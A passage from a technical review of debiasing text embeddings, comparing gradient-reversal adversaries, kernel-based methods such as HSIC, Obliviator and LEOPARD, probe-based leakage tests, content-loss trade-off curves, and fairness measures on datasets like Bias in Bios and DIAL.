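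The encoder's vector goes to two classifiers. One performs the main task, such as predicting sentiment, and the other is the adversary, which predicts the attribute. Between the encoder and the adversary sits a gradient reversal layer, R, which behaves differently in the two directions:

forward: R(h) = h
backward: dR/dh = −λI

On the way forward, the layer passes the vector h on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by −λ (I is the identity matrix, so every number gets the same treatment). No real function has both properties, but software can implement the layer in a few lines. If θ stands for the encoder's weights, φ for the adversary's and μ for the learning rate, each training step makes these updates:

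θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)
φ ← φ − μ ∂L_adv/∂φ

The task classifier updates as usual. The adversary's loss, L_adv, is its cross-entropy on the true labels. The adversary's update lowers this loss, while the minus sign in front of λ makes the encoder's update raise it. For example, if increasing one number in the vector would help the adversary, the encoder learns to decrease it.

Freezing the classifier would stop φ from being updated. Tokpo and Calders's method also differs from gradient reversal in its target. In the worked example, their bias loss lowered the gender number of both the gendered and the neutral sentence. Gradient reversal would lower it in gendered sentences and raise it in neutral ones, moving the two groups towards each other.

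Reversing the gradient of a frozen classifier would not be enough to hide the bias. The loss on the true labels keeps rising after the groups meet, so they would move past each other and swap places. If the classifier is then wrong about every sentence, flipping its predictions recovers every label. A co-trained adversary can learn the swapped positions, and its reversed gradient then pushes the groups back toward each other.

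But the adversary has to learn fast enough to keep up with the encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky point out that the adversary's loss measures the difference between the groups only if the adversary is optimal for the current features. In practice, it takes one step for each step the encoder takes. An encoder could store gender as +1 or −1 and keep switching the sign. The adversary would always be adjusting to the previous arrangement, so its accuracy might hover around 50% even though the vector reveals gender perfectly at any moment. If the encoder stopped changing and the adversary kept training, it would soon find the attribute. A probe tests for this by training a classifier while the encoder stays fixed.

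### Elazar and Goldberg's test

Elazar and Goldberg applied gradient reversal to tweets. They trained on 166,000 tweets from DIAL for race and 160,000 from PAN16 for gender and age, and tested on another 10,000 from each source. PAN16 contains tweets by 436 users. Annotators took the users' ages from LinkedIn profiles and judged their gender from names and photographs.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emoji or user names from tweets, and the encoder's main task was to predict either whether the deleted emoji were positive or negative (the sentiment task) or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that knowing the task label didn't help in guessing the attribute, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

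The probe had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and was trained on the same tweets. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst case for the probe, because it had to find the attribute in the same vectors the adversary had helped remove it from.

On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race soon fell to around chance and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%, but a new probe reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7%.

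| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The adversary removed 59% of the probe's advantage over chance in the first row, but only 16% for gender. The probe was 63.1% accurate for race in the mention task. With equal groups, a decision rule that copied its answers would select one group about 26 percentage points more often than the other.

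Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units, changed its weight λ from the usual 1, and trained up to ten adversaries at once from different starting points. The table gives the lowest probe accuracy from each approach, using the sentiment task for race and the mention task for gender and age. It leaves out a weight of 5 for race because the encoder failed to learn the task at that weight.

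| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Different weight | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Using several adversaries helped most consistently, but no single setting was best for all three attributes, and none removed an attribute completely. For age, an adversary with 500 hidden units gave 54.3%, while one with 5,000 gave 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Training also became less stable as the number of adversaries grew. With five, accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten, the encoder never learned the task.

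Results were worse when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, as attributes and outcomes often are in practice. The probe reached 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one standard adversary, and 58.6% with five. With larger adversaries, it reached between 63.8% and 69.4%. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probe on balanced data, so it could not succeed simply by using sentiment as a proxy for race.

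The attributes were still present even in the vectors of tweets used for adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%. This ruled out the possibility that the training tweets had been cleaned perfectly and only new tweets leaked. Rare words may account for some of the leakage. Tweets whose race label at least nine of ten probes predicted correctly contained rarer words than tweets that split the probes evenly, and the encoder may have had too few chances to learn to hide such words.

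### Does the leakage carry over to new texts?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, later challenged how much these numbers mean. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, they repeated the experiments on gender and age. They trained the probes on the PAN16 tweets as before, then tested them on tweets by other users in the same collection, two new sets of tweets and other kinds of text.

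| Test texts | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets, other authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Tweets from Crowdflower | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

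Outside the original collection, most of the results are close to chance. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new texts. They also asked 28 people to guess the writer's gender for the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently, and the ratings for men's and women's tweets did not differ significantly.

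This is a serious objection to treating a probe's accuracy as a general measure of bias, but it is weaker evidence that the vectors are free of bias. Barrett and colleagues reused probes trained on PAN16 instead of training new ones on the blogs or reviews, where the vectors might encode gender differently. The probes for the encoder without an adversary also failed to transfer, so the test cannot distinguish a debiased encoder from an ordinary one. Age in blogs is an exception, since the probe reached 55.1% with the adversary and only 50.6% without it.

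They did not retest race, the attribute with the most leakage. A probe for race would probably also transfer best, at least to other tweets from DIAL, because the model that assigned the race labels used the words in the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg's 59.7% on unseen tweets is consistent with this, although those tweets came from the same corpus.

### A much larger gap for sentiment

The gap between the adversary and a new classifier can be far wider than it was for tweets. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018), later published as *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting* (2019), Subramanian, Lample and colleagues trained an autoencoder on reviews with an adversary that predicted each review's sentiment. The decoder received the sentiment label separately, so in principle the vector did not need to contain it. After training, they fitted a new classifier with the same architecture as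 the adversary.

| Weight on the adversary's loss | Adversary's accuracy | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.47% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.63% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% |

At a weight of 0.1, the new classifier did slightly better than it had with no adversary, even though adversarial training seemed to have removed nearly all the sentiment. Even at a weight of 10, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a classifier given the reviews themselves, so most of the sentiment remained in the embedding.

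It is unclear why sentiment survives so much better than race or gender. One likely reason is that the autoencoder has to rebuild the text. The decoder can't determine from the label "positive" alone whether the food was "delicious" or the staff "friendly", so the encoder has to pass on words that also reveal the sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder only had to predict a label unrelated to the attribute. Tokpo and Calders's encoder has a task more like the autoencoder's, because the content loss rewards it for reproducing z in full.

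Subramanian and colleagues later built a rewriting system without an adversary. They trained it to change a review's sentiment and then restore the original from the result, which teaches the decoder to follow the requested label whatever the vector contains. Adding an adversary made the system worse. On full Yelp reviews, overlap with the original text fell from 54.5 to 45.5 BLEU, and the share of outputs with the right attribute fell from 87% to 86%.

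A decoder can therefore overwrite an attribute that is still in the vector. Tokpo and Calders's Token Decoder trains only on neutral text, so it may have learned to ignore some of the gender information it receives. A neutral output would then be weak evidence that gender has been removed from ẑ. Any gender information left in ẑ is unimportant if the embedding is used only for rewriting, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the same embedding to search or sort documents.

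### Recent probing studies

Co-trained adversaries still fail this test, at least in some settings. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays and used gradient reversal to hide the patient's sex. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's image than to a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is chance. On one task, detecting fluid in the lungs, new probes scored 0.98 on networks trained without an adversary and 0.95 on networks trained with one. Probes could still recover sex at all eight adversary strengths they tried.

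In the same study, whether a removal method appeared to work depended heavily on the choice of probe. In an exploratory comparison, one method left linear probes near chance while nonlinear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.91. Another method, which adds random noise to every vector, passed when a probe received one noisy vector per image, with scores of 0.50 to 0.54, but failed when the probe received the noise-free average or several noisy versions of the same image. Some methods, including kernel-based erasure and an ensemble of adversaries at its strongest setting, brought every probe close to chance, but the ensemble missed the team's criterion on a second set of images. Parikh and colleagues ran each setting only once and caution that the comparison does not show a general failure of any method.

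*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied gradient reversal to speech recordings. Raising the adversaries' weight from 1 to 5 reduced a linear probe's accuracy in predicting gender from 85% to 67%, and a nonlinear probe's from 78% to 70%. These figures are hard to interpret because about 80% of the speakers were men, so a probe that always predicted "male" would probably score higher than most of them. The printed results for the two lowest weights are also identical to those for the encoder without an adversary, which suggests a copying error. The loss of speaker information is clearer, because the embeddings' AUROC for telling whether two recordings came from the same speaker fell from 0.83 at the lowest weight to 0.62 at the highest.

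Adversarial training is also often criticised as unstable. *BLIND* (2022), a study of debiasing without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training, tried at an early stage, was "highly unstable and impractical". Debiasing against a frozen classifier avoids that problem, which is an advantage if it does not leave much more bias for a new classifier to find.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a frozen classifier with a co-trained one on the same task, so it is still unknown whether debiasing against a frozen one leaves more bias for a new classifier to find. Elazar and Goldberg came closest with a variation in which they trained the adversary by itself for a while before letting its gradient reach the encoder. This brought no improvement, but the adversary kept learning afterwards, so it was never frozen.

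An embedding trained against a frozen classifier would probably leak at least as much about the attribute as one trained against an adversary that keeps learning, because the frozen classifier cannot adapt to the encoder. However, a learning adversary may cause the encoder to keep shifting the attribute from one feature to another, while a frozen classifier creates no pressure to do so once the encoder's loss against it is low.

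A direct test would train the same encoder on the same sentences, with the same content loss and the same Bias Detector as a starting point. Because Tokpo and Calders's method differs from gradient reversal both in freezing the classifier and in its target, the test needs four versions:

| | Classifier frozen | Classifier keeps learning from the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder aims for "neutral" on every sentence | Tokpo and Calders's method | New combination |
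| Encoder raises the loss on the true labels | New combination | Gradient reversal |

A fifth version with no bias loss would show how much bias each of the other four removes. Another useful test would update the classifier only every 100 or 1,000 steps, since occasional updates might catch most of the leakage without making training unstable.

The experimenters should compare the versions at equal content scores, not at equal values of λ, because the same λ can have very different effects on different losses. For each version, they would train several kinds of linear and nonlinear probe on the finished vectors. Following Barrett and colleagues, they would then test these probes on authors and sources the probes had not seen, and also train fresh probes on the new sources. With 10,000 balanced test sentences, the standard error of a probe near chance is about half a percentage point, so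 a leak as large as Elazar and Goldberg's 56.0% would be easy to detect. With the roughly 1,000 sentences in each of Tokpo and Calders's test sets, it would be about 1.6 points, and a difference of two or three points between versions could easily be noise.

If the frozen versions leaked much more than the others, the fix would be to keep training the classifier, or at least to update it occasionally. If all four leaked about equally, freezing would not be the main problem. The more likely cause would be the content loss, which rewards the encoder in every version for staying close to the biased z.

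## How much content is lost at each level of removal

A debiasing method can reduce any probe to chance accuracy by giving every sentence the same vector, so a probe's accuracy means little without a measure of the content that is left. Researchers draw trade-off curves to show both. They debias the same embeddings at several strengths and, at each strength, train one new classifier to predict the attribute being removed and another to do a content task. They then plot the two accuracies against each other, with one point for each strength. At the ideal point, attribute accuracy is at chance and task accuracy is as high as it was before debiasing.

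The usual dataset is Bias in Bios, where gender is the attribute to remove and predicting a person's occupation from 28 options is the content task. About 53.7% of the biographies describe men, so chance accuracy for a gender probe is 53.7% rather than 50%, because a probe that always predicts "man" would achieve it.

### Why one point can mislead

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, publish an unusually complete curve. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps some dimensions of the embedding and discards the rest, and the number it keeps sets the strength. They started from BERT vectors of 768 numbers:

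| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no debiasing) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Going from 768 dimensions to 250 lowers gender accuracy by about 40 points and profession accuracy by 10. Going from 250 to 50 lowers gender accuracy by less than 6 more points but profession accuracy by another 16. For each point drop in gender accuracy, profession accuracy falls by about a quarter of a point in the first step and almost three points in the second. The total loss in profession accuracy is 10 points at 250 dimensions and 26 at 50, so a paper's estimate of the content lost to debiasing depends on which level it reports.

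Comparing methods at single points can also be meaningless. KRaM, an earlier method that trains a nonlinear network to disperse the vectors within each gender, scored 56.4% for gender and 51.4% for profession in the same tests. KRaM removes more gender information than LEOPARD with 250 dimensions but loses much more content, so neither is clearly better. LEOPARD with 150 dimensions removes more gender information than KRaM and loses less content.

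Values on the attribute axis depend on which probes are used. Akbari and colleagues report one case where neural-network probes performed at chance while a support vector machine predicted the attribute with about 80% accuracy. When they compressed the vectors first, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the networks had failed because they were hard to train, not because the information was gone. For their curves, Akbari and colleagues run three neural networks and seven support vector machines at each point and plot the highest accuracy.

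### Measuring dependence with a kernel

The methods that come closest to chance do not use a classifier during training. Their bias term is HSIC, the measure of dependence that is zero when no smooth function of the vector covaries with any function of the attribute. One can calculate it without searching for those functions, by using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is

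k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

It gives 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. For n sentences, let K be the table of these scores for every pair. Let L be a second table, with a 1 for each pair of sentences that have the same label and a 0 for every other pair. Then

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

where H is a matrix that subtracts the averages from the rows and columns. HSIC is high when sentences with the same label also tend to have similar vectors. For two groups of equal size, the formula reduces to

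HSIC = ¼ × (average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups)

with each sentence's similarity to itself counted in the first average.

HSIC detects differences between groups that comparing their average embeddings would miss. In the earlier example, each embedding is a single number, −1 or +1 in one group and −2 or +2 in the other, so both groups average zero. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.53 within groups and 0.31 between them, and HSIC is about 0.06. If the second group's numbers were also −1 and +1, the two average similarities would be equal and HSIC would be zero.

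Unlike Tokpo and Calders's bias loss, HSIC compares the groups with each other, so an encoder cannot lower it by moving both groups in the same direction while leaving the gap between them unchanged.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, works on vectors that a language model has already produced. It repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network that turns the current vectors into new ones, ẑ, by minimising

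   HSIC(ẑ, S) − τ₁ HSIC(ẑ, z) − τ₂ HSIC(ẑ, x) − τ₃ HSIC(ẑ, Y)

S is the attribute, z the original vector, x the network's input in this round and Y the task label. The first term penalises dependence on the attribute, and the others reward dependence on the content. Without task labels, the last term drops out. The second step is to look for smooth functions of ẑ that covary as strongly as possible with z, x and Y but not at all with S. Their values are the input for the next round.

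The network tends to remove content that is only weakly represented in the vectors. The second step makes that content more prominent, so the next round is more likely to keep it. When Akbari and colleagues used a single network and skipped the second step, both accuracies fell at first and then oscillated, and gender accuracy never reached chance. The full method works gradually, so the vectors from successive rounds also provide the points on the curve.

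In the Obliviator paper's tests, Obliviator reached chance on every dataset and earlier methods did not. On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the content task, the best earlier method stopped 14 points above chance for gender in Bias in Bios. For race in the DIAL tweets, it stopped 12 points above chance when the task was detecting mentions of other users and 13 when the task was predicting sentiment. On ordinary BERT vectors, without task labels, the gaps were 8, 12 and 9 points, in the same order. On LEOPARD's curve, the last few points of removal lose the most content, and a method that never gets near chance has not yet incurred that loss.

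The sample used for debiasing also affects the cost. Akbari and colleagues drew samples of DIAL in which race and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the most skewed one, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. These are the sentiment accuracies as Obliviator, without task labels, removed more and more of the information about race:

| Race accuracy | Balanced sample | 60% skew | 70% skew | 80% skew |
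|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Removing nearly all the information about race lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point with a balanced sample and by almost 15 points with the most skewed one. The tweets came from the same collection, and the language model was the same in every column, so only the sampling can explain the difference. Akbari and colleagues say that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the vectors depend on race in general. In a skewed sample, happy wording predicts race, so the method removes information about sentiment along with information about race.

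Part of the loss would be unavoidable if future tweets had the same skew. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the correlation bound would limit accuracy to 70% once all information about race was removed. Obliviator's accuracy of 57.8% is well below that limit, even though its vectors still contain a little information about race.

### Rebuilding the vector instead of resembling it

Like Tokpo and Calders's content loss, Obliviator's terms for z and x conflict with the bias term because z and x contain the attribute. Simai and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving the decoder the attribute separately. Their loss, described earlier, is a reconstruction error plus λ HSIC(ẑ, S).

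Simai and colleagues also object to HSIC as a measure of content. Halving every number in a vector loses no information, because one can double them again, but it changes the similarity scores and therefore HSIC. They use this to prove that two vectors can have the same HSIC with the original but contain different amounts of information about it. Maximising HSIC may therefore produce vectors that score higher under the kernel but preserve less information. The bias term doesn't have this problem, because it only has to reach zero.

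Simai and colleagues use a two-layer network to encode each original vector as 512 numbers, and a second two-layer network to rebuild the original from those numbers and the attribute. They train both networks together on the same loss, with no adversary. Before calculating HSIC, they rescale every vector to length 1. Otherwise the encoder could lower the bias term just by shrinking the vectors, as in the worked example.

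Each point on the curve comes from a separate model trained with a different value of λ. On BERT vectors from Bias in Bios, profession accuracy was 76% to 77% for λ between 0.1 and 0.5. At λ = 5, gender accuracy fell to 54.7%, about one point above chance, and profession accuracy fell to 72.3%. Higher values removed little more gender information. Longer training had a similar effect. Between 200 and 500 passes through the data, gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7% and profession accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%. Two studies that use the same loss function and λ could therefore report different drops in profession accuracy because one trained for longer.

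Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on vectors from four language models. Their method never used profession labels, while one of the two versions of Obliviator did.

| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% without labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
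| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA (1 billion parameters) | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

At each of these levels of leakage, their method kept more profession information than Obliviator, even when Obliviator used labels. On BERT vectors, the advantage was 13 points over Obliviator with labels and 18 over Obliviator without them. Both methods use HSIC to penalise bias, so the difference must come from the rest of the design, and the content term is the most obvious candidate. On DIAL, their method matched the version of Obliviator that uses labels on the mention task and did better on sentiment at low leakage.

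The table cannot be used to rank the language models, because gender accuracy in the LLaMA row is still 63%, more than nine points above chance, and LEOPARD's curve suggests that much of the content loss occurs as accuracy falls further. The figures also overstate the methods' performance somewhat, because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, whereas Akbari and colleagues plotted the worst of theirs.

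Other probes recovered slightly more of the attribute from some of Simai and colleagues' vectors. For gender in Bias in Bios, three other kinds of probe scored between 54.3% and 56.8%. For race in the mention task, where chance is about 50%, one kind of neural network scored 52.9% and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training vectors, scored 57.3%.

Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the vectors were independent of race on the two DIAL tasks. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the race labels many times and recalculates HSIC after each shuffle. If the true labels give a higher value than nearly all the shuffled ones, the vectors and race are probably dependent. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test found no dependence in any of 20 samples for either task. With 5,000 tweets, it found dependence in 13 of 20 samples for mentions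 and 10 of 20 for sentiment. For the original BERT vectors, it found dependence every time, even with 1,000 tweets. So the method leaves some dependence on race, but detecting it takes thousands of tweets.

### Do nonlinear maps damage other content?

Saillenfest and Lemberger suspect that nonlinear debiasing itself causes content loss. A neural network can stretch and fold the embedding space, which may move sentences closer together or further apart for reasons unrelated to the attribute. They also point out that the networks in KRaM and a related method, FaRM, learn functions that are invertible in principle, although erasure is supposed to be irreversible.

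LEOPARD therefore uses a projection, which is linear. It learns a matrix U with one column for each dimension to keep, and replaces z by UUᵀz. Distances within the kept dimensions do not change, and whatever lies outside them is gone for good. The loss is

L = MMD² + γ ‖UᵀU − I‖²

The second term keeps the columns of U at right angles to each other and at length 1. The first, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distributions of the groups:

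MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

For two equal-sized groups and the same kernel, this is eight times the HSIC in the formula above. Simai and colleagues' method, LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore penalise essentially the same thing, but differ in how they protect content.

LEOPARD works better if LEACE first makes the group averages equal, as in the table above. Without LEACE, keeping 50 dimensions gave 69.0% for gender and 67.9% for profession. With LEACE, keeping 350 dimensions gave 67.4% for gender and 72.7% for profession, so less gender information leaked and more content survived. LEACE alone barely changed either figure, giving 98.6% for gender and 79.8% for profession.

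The best evidence for the argument comes from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who removed gender from GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word embeddings. They measured content in two ways. The first was the share of each word's neighbours that stayed the same. They counted the nearest half of the dataset as neighbours, so chance is 50%. The second was the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores for pairs of words and human ratings.

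| Method | Gender accuracy (chance 50%) | Neighbours kept | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 100.0% | 100% | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 67% | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 62% | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 125 dimensions | 51.8% | 76% | 0.64 |
| LEOPARD alone, 75 dimensions | 57.3% | 75% | 0.45 |

LEOPARD after LEACE removed slightly more gender information than the nonlinear methods and preserved more content by both measures. LEOPARD alone kept almost as many neighbours as the combination but had the lowest correlation with human ratings in the table. A linear map can evidently damage word meanings too, and the damage can show up in one measure of content but not the other.

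On DIAL, the nonlinear methods did better. FaRM and KRaM both reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. LEOPARD with 15 dimensions reduced race accuracy only to 57.2% and kept sentiment accuracy at 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to race being encoded nonlinearly in these vectors, so that a projection has to discard many dimensions to hide it. Simai and colleagues' network is also nonlinear, and on Bias in Bios it kept about 74% profession accuracy, compared with 65.5% for LEOPARD at roughly the same leakage. Nonlinear maps can damage unrelated content, but they don't have to if the loss penalises the damage.

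### Is the cost in the data or in the method?

The loss of content on these curves could be an unavoidable result of the correlation between occupation and gender in the data. It could also come from the language model that produced the vectors and the objective used to debias them, in which case a better model and objective would reduce it. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) distinguishes a label-space trade-off, which depends on how the task labels and the attribute are related, from a data-space trade-off, which also depends on the data available for predicting them. A better language model can improve only the data-space trade-off.

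One can roughly estimate the label-space limit for Bias in Bios. Saillenfest and Lemberger report that a classifier trained on the original BERT vectors assigns women and men to occupations in different proportions, and that these differences add up to 0.57 over the 28 occupations. Suppose the true proportions differ by about the same amount. Then, by the correlation bound extended to many occupations, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least half of this sum, or 0.285, once gender is completely removed. The overall error is lowest, at about 13%, if all the errors fall on women, the smaller group.

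By this estimate, the correlation between gender and occupation would still allow about 87% accuracy. The classifier reached only 80% before any debiasing, so the correlation alone doesn't explain a fall to 74% or 56%. However, the estimate assumes vectors that identify every occupation perfectly. Real vectors don't, so their limit must be lower, by an unknown amount.

The objective accounts for a large part of the lost content. On the same BERT vectors and at about the same leakage, profession accuracy was 56% with Obliviator run without labels and 74% with Simai and colleagues' method, so at least 18 points of Obliviator's loss were avoidable. The roughly six points still lost with Simai and colleagues' method could come from the data, the vectors or the method itself.

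The evidence that the choice of language model affects how much content is lost comes mainly from Obliviator. Its trade-off curves for GPT-2 were much like those for BERT, but those for LLaMA and DeepSeek were better. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels to guide the debiasing of DeepSeek vectors, profession accuracy fell only slightly as gender accuracy dropped to chance. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession.

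Simai and colleagues report worse results for the same combination. At 57% gender accuracy, Obliviator kept at most about 70% profession accuracy on DeepSeek vectors, compared with 84.8% before debiasing. Their own method lost more than eight percentage points of profession accuracy. The language models also differ in vector size as well as quality. A DeepSeek vector has 4,096 numbers and a BERT vector has 768, so DeepSeek's may have more room to separate gender from occupation. It is plausible that debiasing removes less content from the vectors of better models, but this comparison does not establish that quality is the reason.

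Task labels help because the method can use them to identify which content to keep. The benefit was largest on DIAL, where Obliviator with labels removed race with almost no loss of accuracy on either task. The vectors only weakly encode whether a tweet mentions another user, so without labels the method is likely to remove that information too. Occupation is more prominent in a biography, so labels made less difference there until the last stages of removal.

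A high score on one task does not mean the rest of the content survived. At one stage of debiasing fine-tuned BERT vectors, Obliviator had lowered the accuracy of gender prediction to about 60% while keeping that of profession prediction at about 85%. By then each vector consisted of just three numbers. Those may be enough to sort biographies by occupation, but a rewriting system could hardly tell from them whether a company event was for parents or for children.

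Conversely, a vector can preserve as much information as possible and still be useless for the task, as in the earlier example of topic and gender. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), a method can reach the limit in Simai and colleagues' theorem, H(z | S), when the groups have the same distribution apart from the names of the values. The method then pairs each value in one group with an equally common value in the other and gives both the same new vector.

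In the earlier example, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. People with the more common occupation for their gender (female nurses and male surgeons) get one vector, and female surgeons and male nurses get the other. The vectors are independent of gender and reach the information limit exactly. Yet with equal numbers of women and men, half the people with each vector are nurses, so a classifier could only guess a person's occupation, although the correlation bound would allow 70% accuracy. How much content debiasing removes therefore depends on what one counts as content, even when the data and the level of removal are the same.

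None of these curves covers an encoder trained against a frozen classifier. Drawing one would only require training Tokpo and Calders's encoder at several values of λ and probing each set of vectors. If real encoders behave like the one in the worked example, gender accuracy would stay high along most of the curve and reach chance only when almost no content was left.

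## Whether debiased embeddings lead to fairer decisions

Probes and trade-off curves describe the embedding itself. Someone who sorts job applicants by their embeddings also needs to know whether the resulting decisions are fair, and debiasing the embeddings does not guarantee that.

### Two measures of fairness

Demographic parity means that a classifier gives the positive label to the same share of each group. If ŷ is the prediction and S the attribute, the demographic parity gap is

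|P(ŷ = 1 | S = woman) − P(ŷ = 1 | S = man)|

The gap in true-positive rates covers only the people who really have the positive label, y = 1:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, S = woman) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, S = man)

Suppose a classifier has to find the surgeons in a group of 100 women and 100 men, where 20 of the women and 60 of the men are surgeons. If it picks exactly the surgeons, the true-positive rates are equal, but it has picked 20% of the women and 60% of the men, a demographic parity gap of 40 percentage points. If it instead picks 40 women, including all 20 surgeons, and 40 men, all of them surgeons, the demographic parity gap is zero, but it has found every female surgeon and only two-thirds of the male ones.

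If an embedding is independent of gender, any classifier that uses only that embedding will satisfy demographic parity. Its true-positive rates can still differ between genders, as they do in the second case.

Most debiased embeddings still contain some information about the attribute, and the classifier that makes the decisions is trained on its own data. If occupation and gender are correlated in that data, any remaining trace of gender helps to predict occupation, so the classifier will learn to use it. A faint trace is enough, because the classifier can give it more weight. Many systems also fine-tune the encoder for the new task. The encoder then processes the original text, including pronouns, and can relearn what debiasing removed.

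### Tokpo and colleagues' test of three methods

A year after publishing their rewriting system, Tokpo and Calders examined this problem with two other researchers. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, applied three debiasing methods to two language models, BERT-large and ALBERT-large:

- **Counterfactual data augmentation** trains the model on extra copies of its texts in which the gendered words are swapped, such as "he" for "she".
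- **Context-debias** retrains the model so that the vectors of stereotyped words, such as "nurse", are at right angles to fixed average vectors for gendered words. A second loss term keeps all the vectors close to their original values.
- **Sent-debias** is Liang and colleagues' method of removing a few gender directions from sentence embeddings.

Context-debias is the closest of these to Tokpo and Calders's dual objective, since it also weighs a fixed measure of bias against closeness to the original vectors.

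The team first scored the models with two existing tests. SEAT compares how close the vectors of stereotyped words are to those of male and female words. LPBS compares how likely a model is to fill the gap in a sentence such as "_ is a doctor" with a male or a female word.

They then trained a probe to tell female words, such as "she" and "mothers", from male ones by their vectors. It was right at least 94% of the time on gendered words it had not seen. Finally, they gave it stereotyped words, such as "softball" and "engineer", taken from sentences with no gendered words. Probe accuracy is the share of these that it assigned to the stereotypical gender, and probe confidence is the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5. These are the results for BERT:

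| Method | SEAT | LPBS | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 |

Context-debias does very well on SEAT but worse than no debiasing on LPBS, while Sent-debias improves the LPBS score and leaves the SEAT score unchanged. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could conclude that a method works or that it doesn't, depending on which test they chose.

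Sent-debias is a clear case of hidden bias. The probe's confidence fell almost to zero, but its predictions still matched the stereotype about as often as before. On ALBERT, confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.02, while accuracy went from 83% to 82%. A later classifier could amplify the weak signal that remains.

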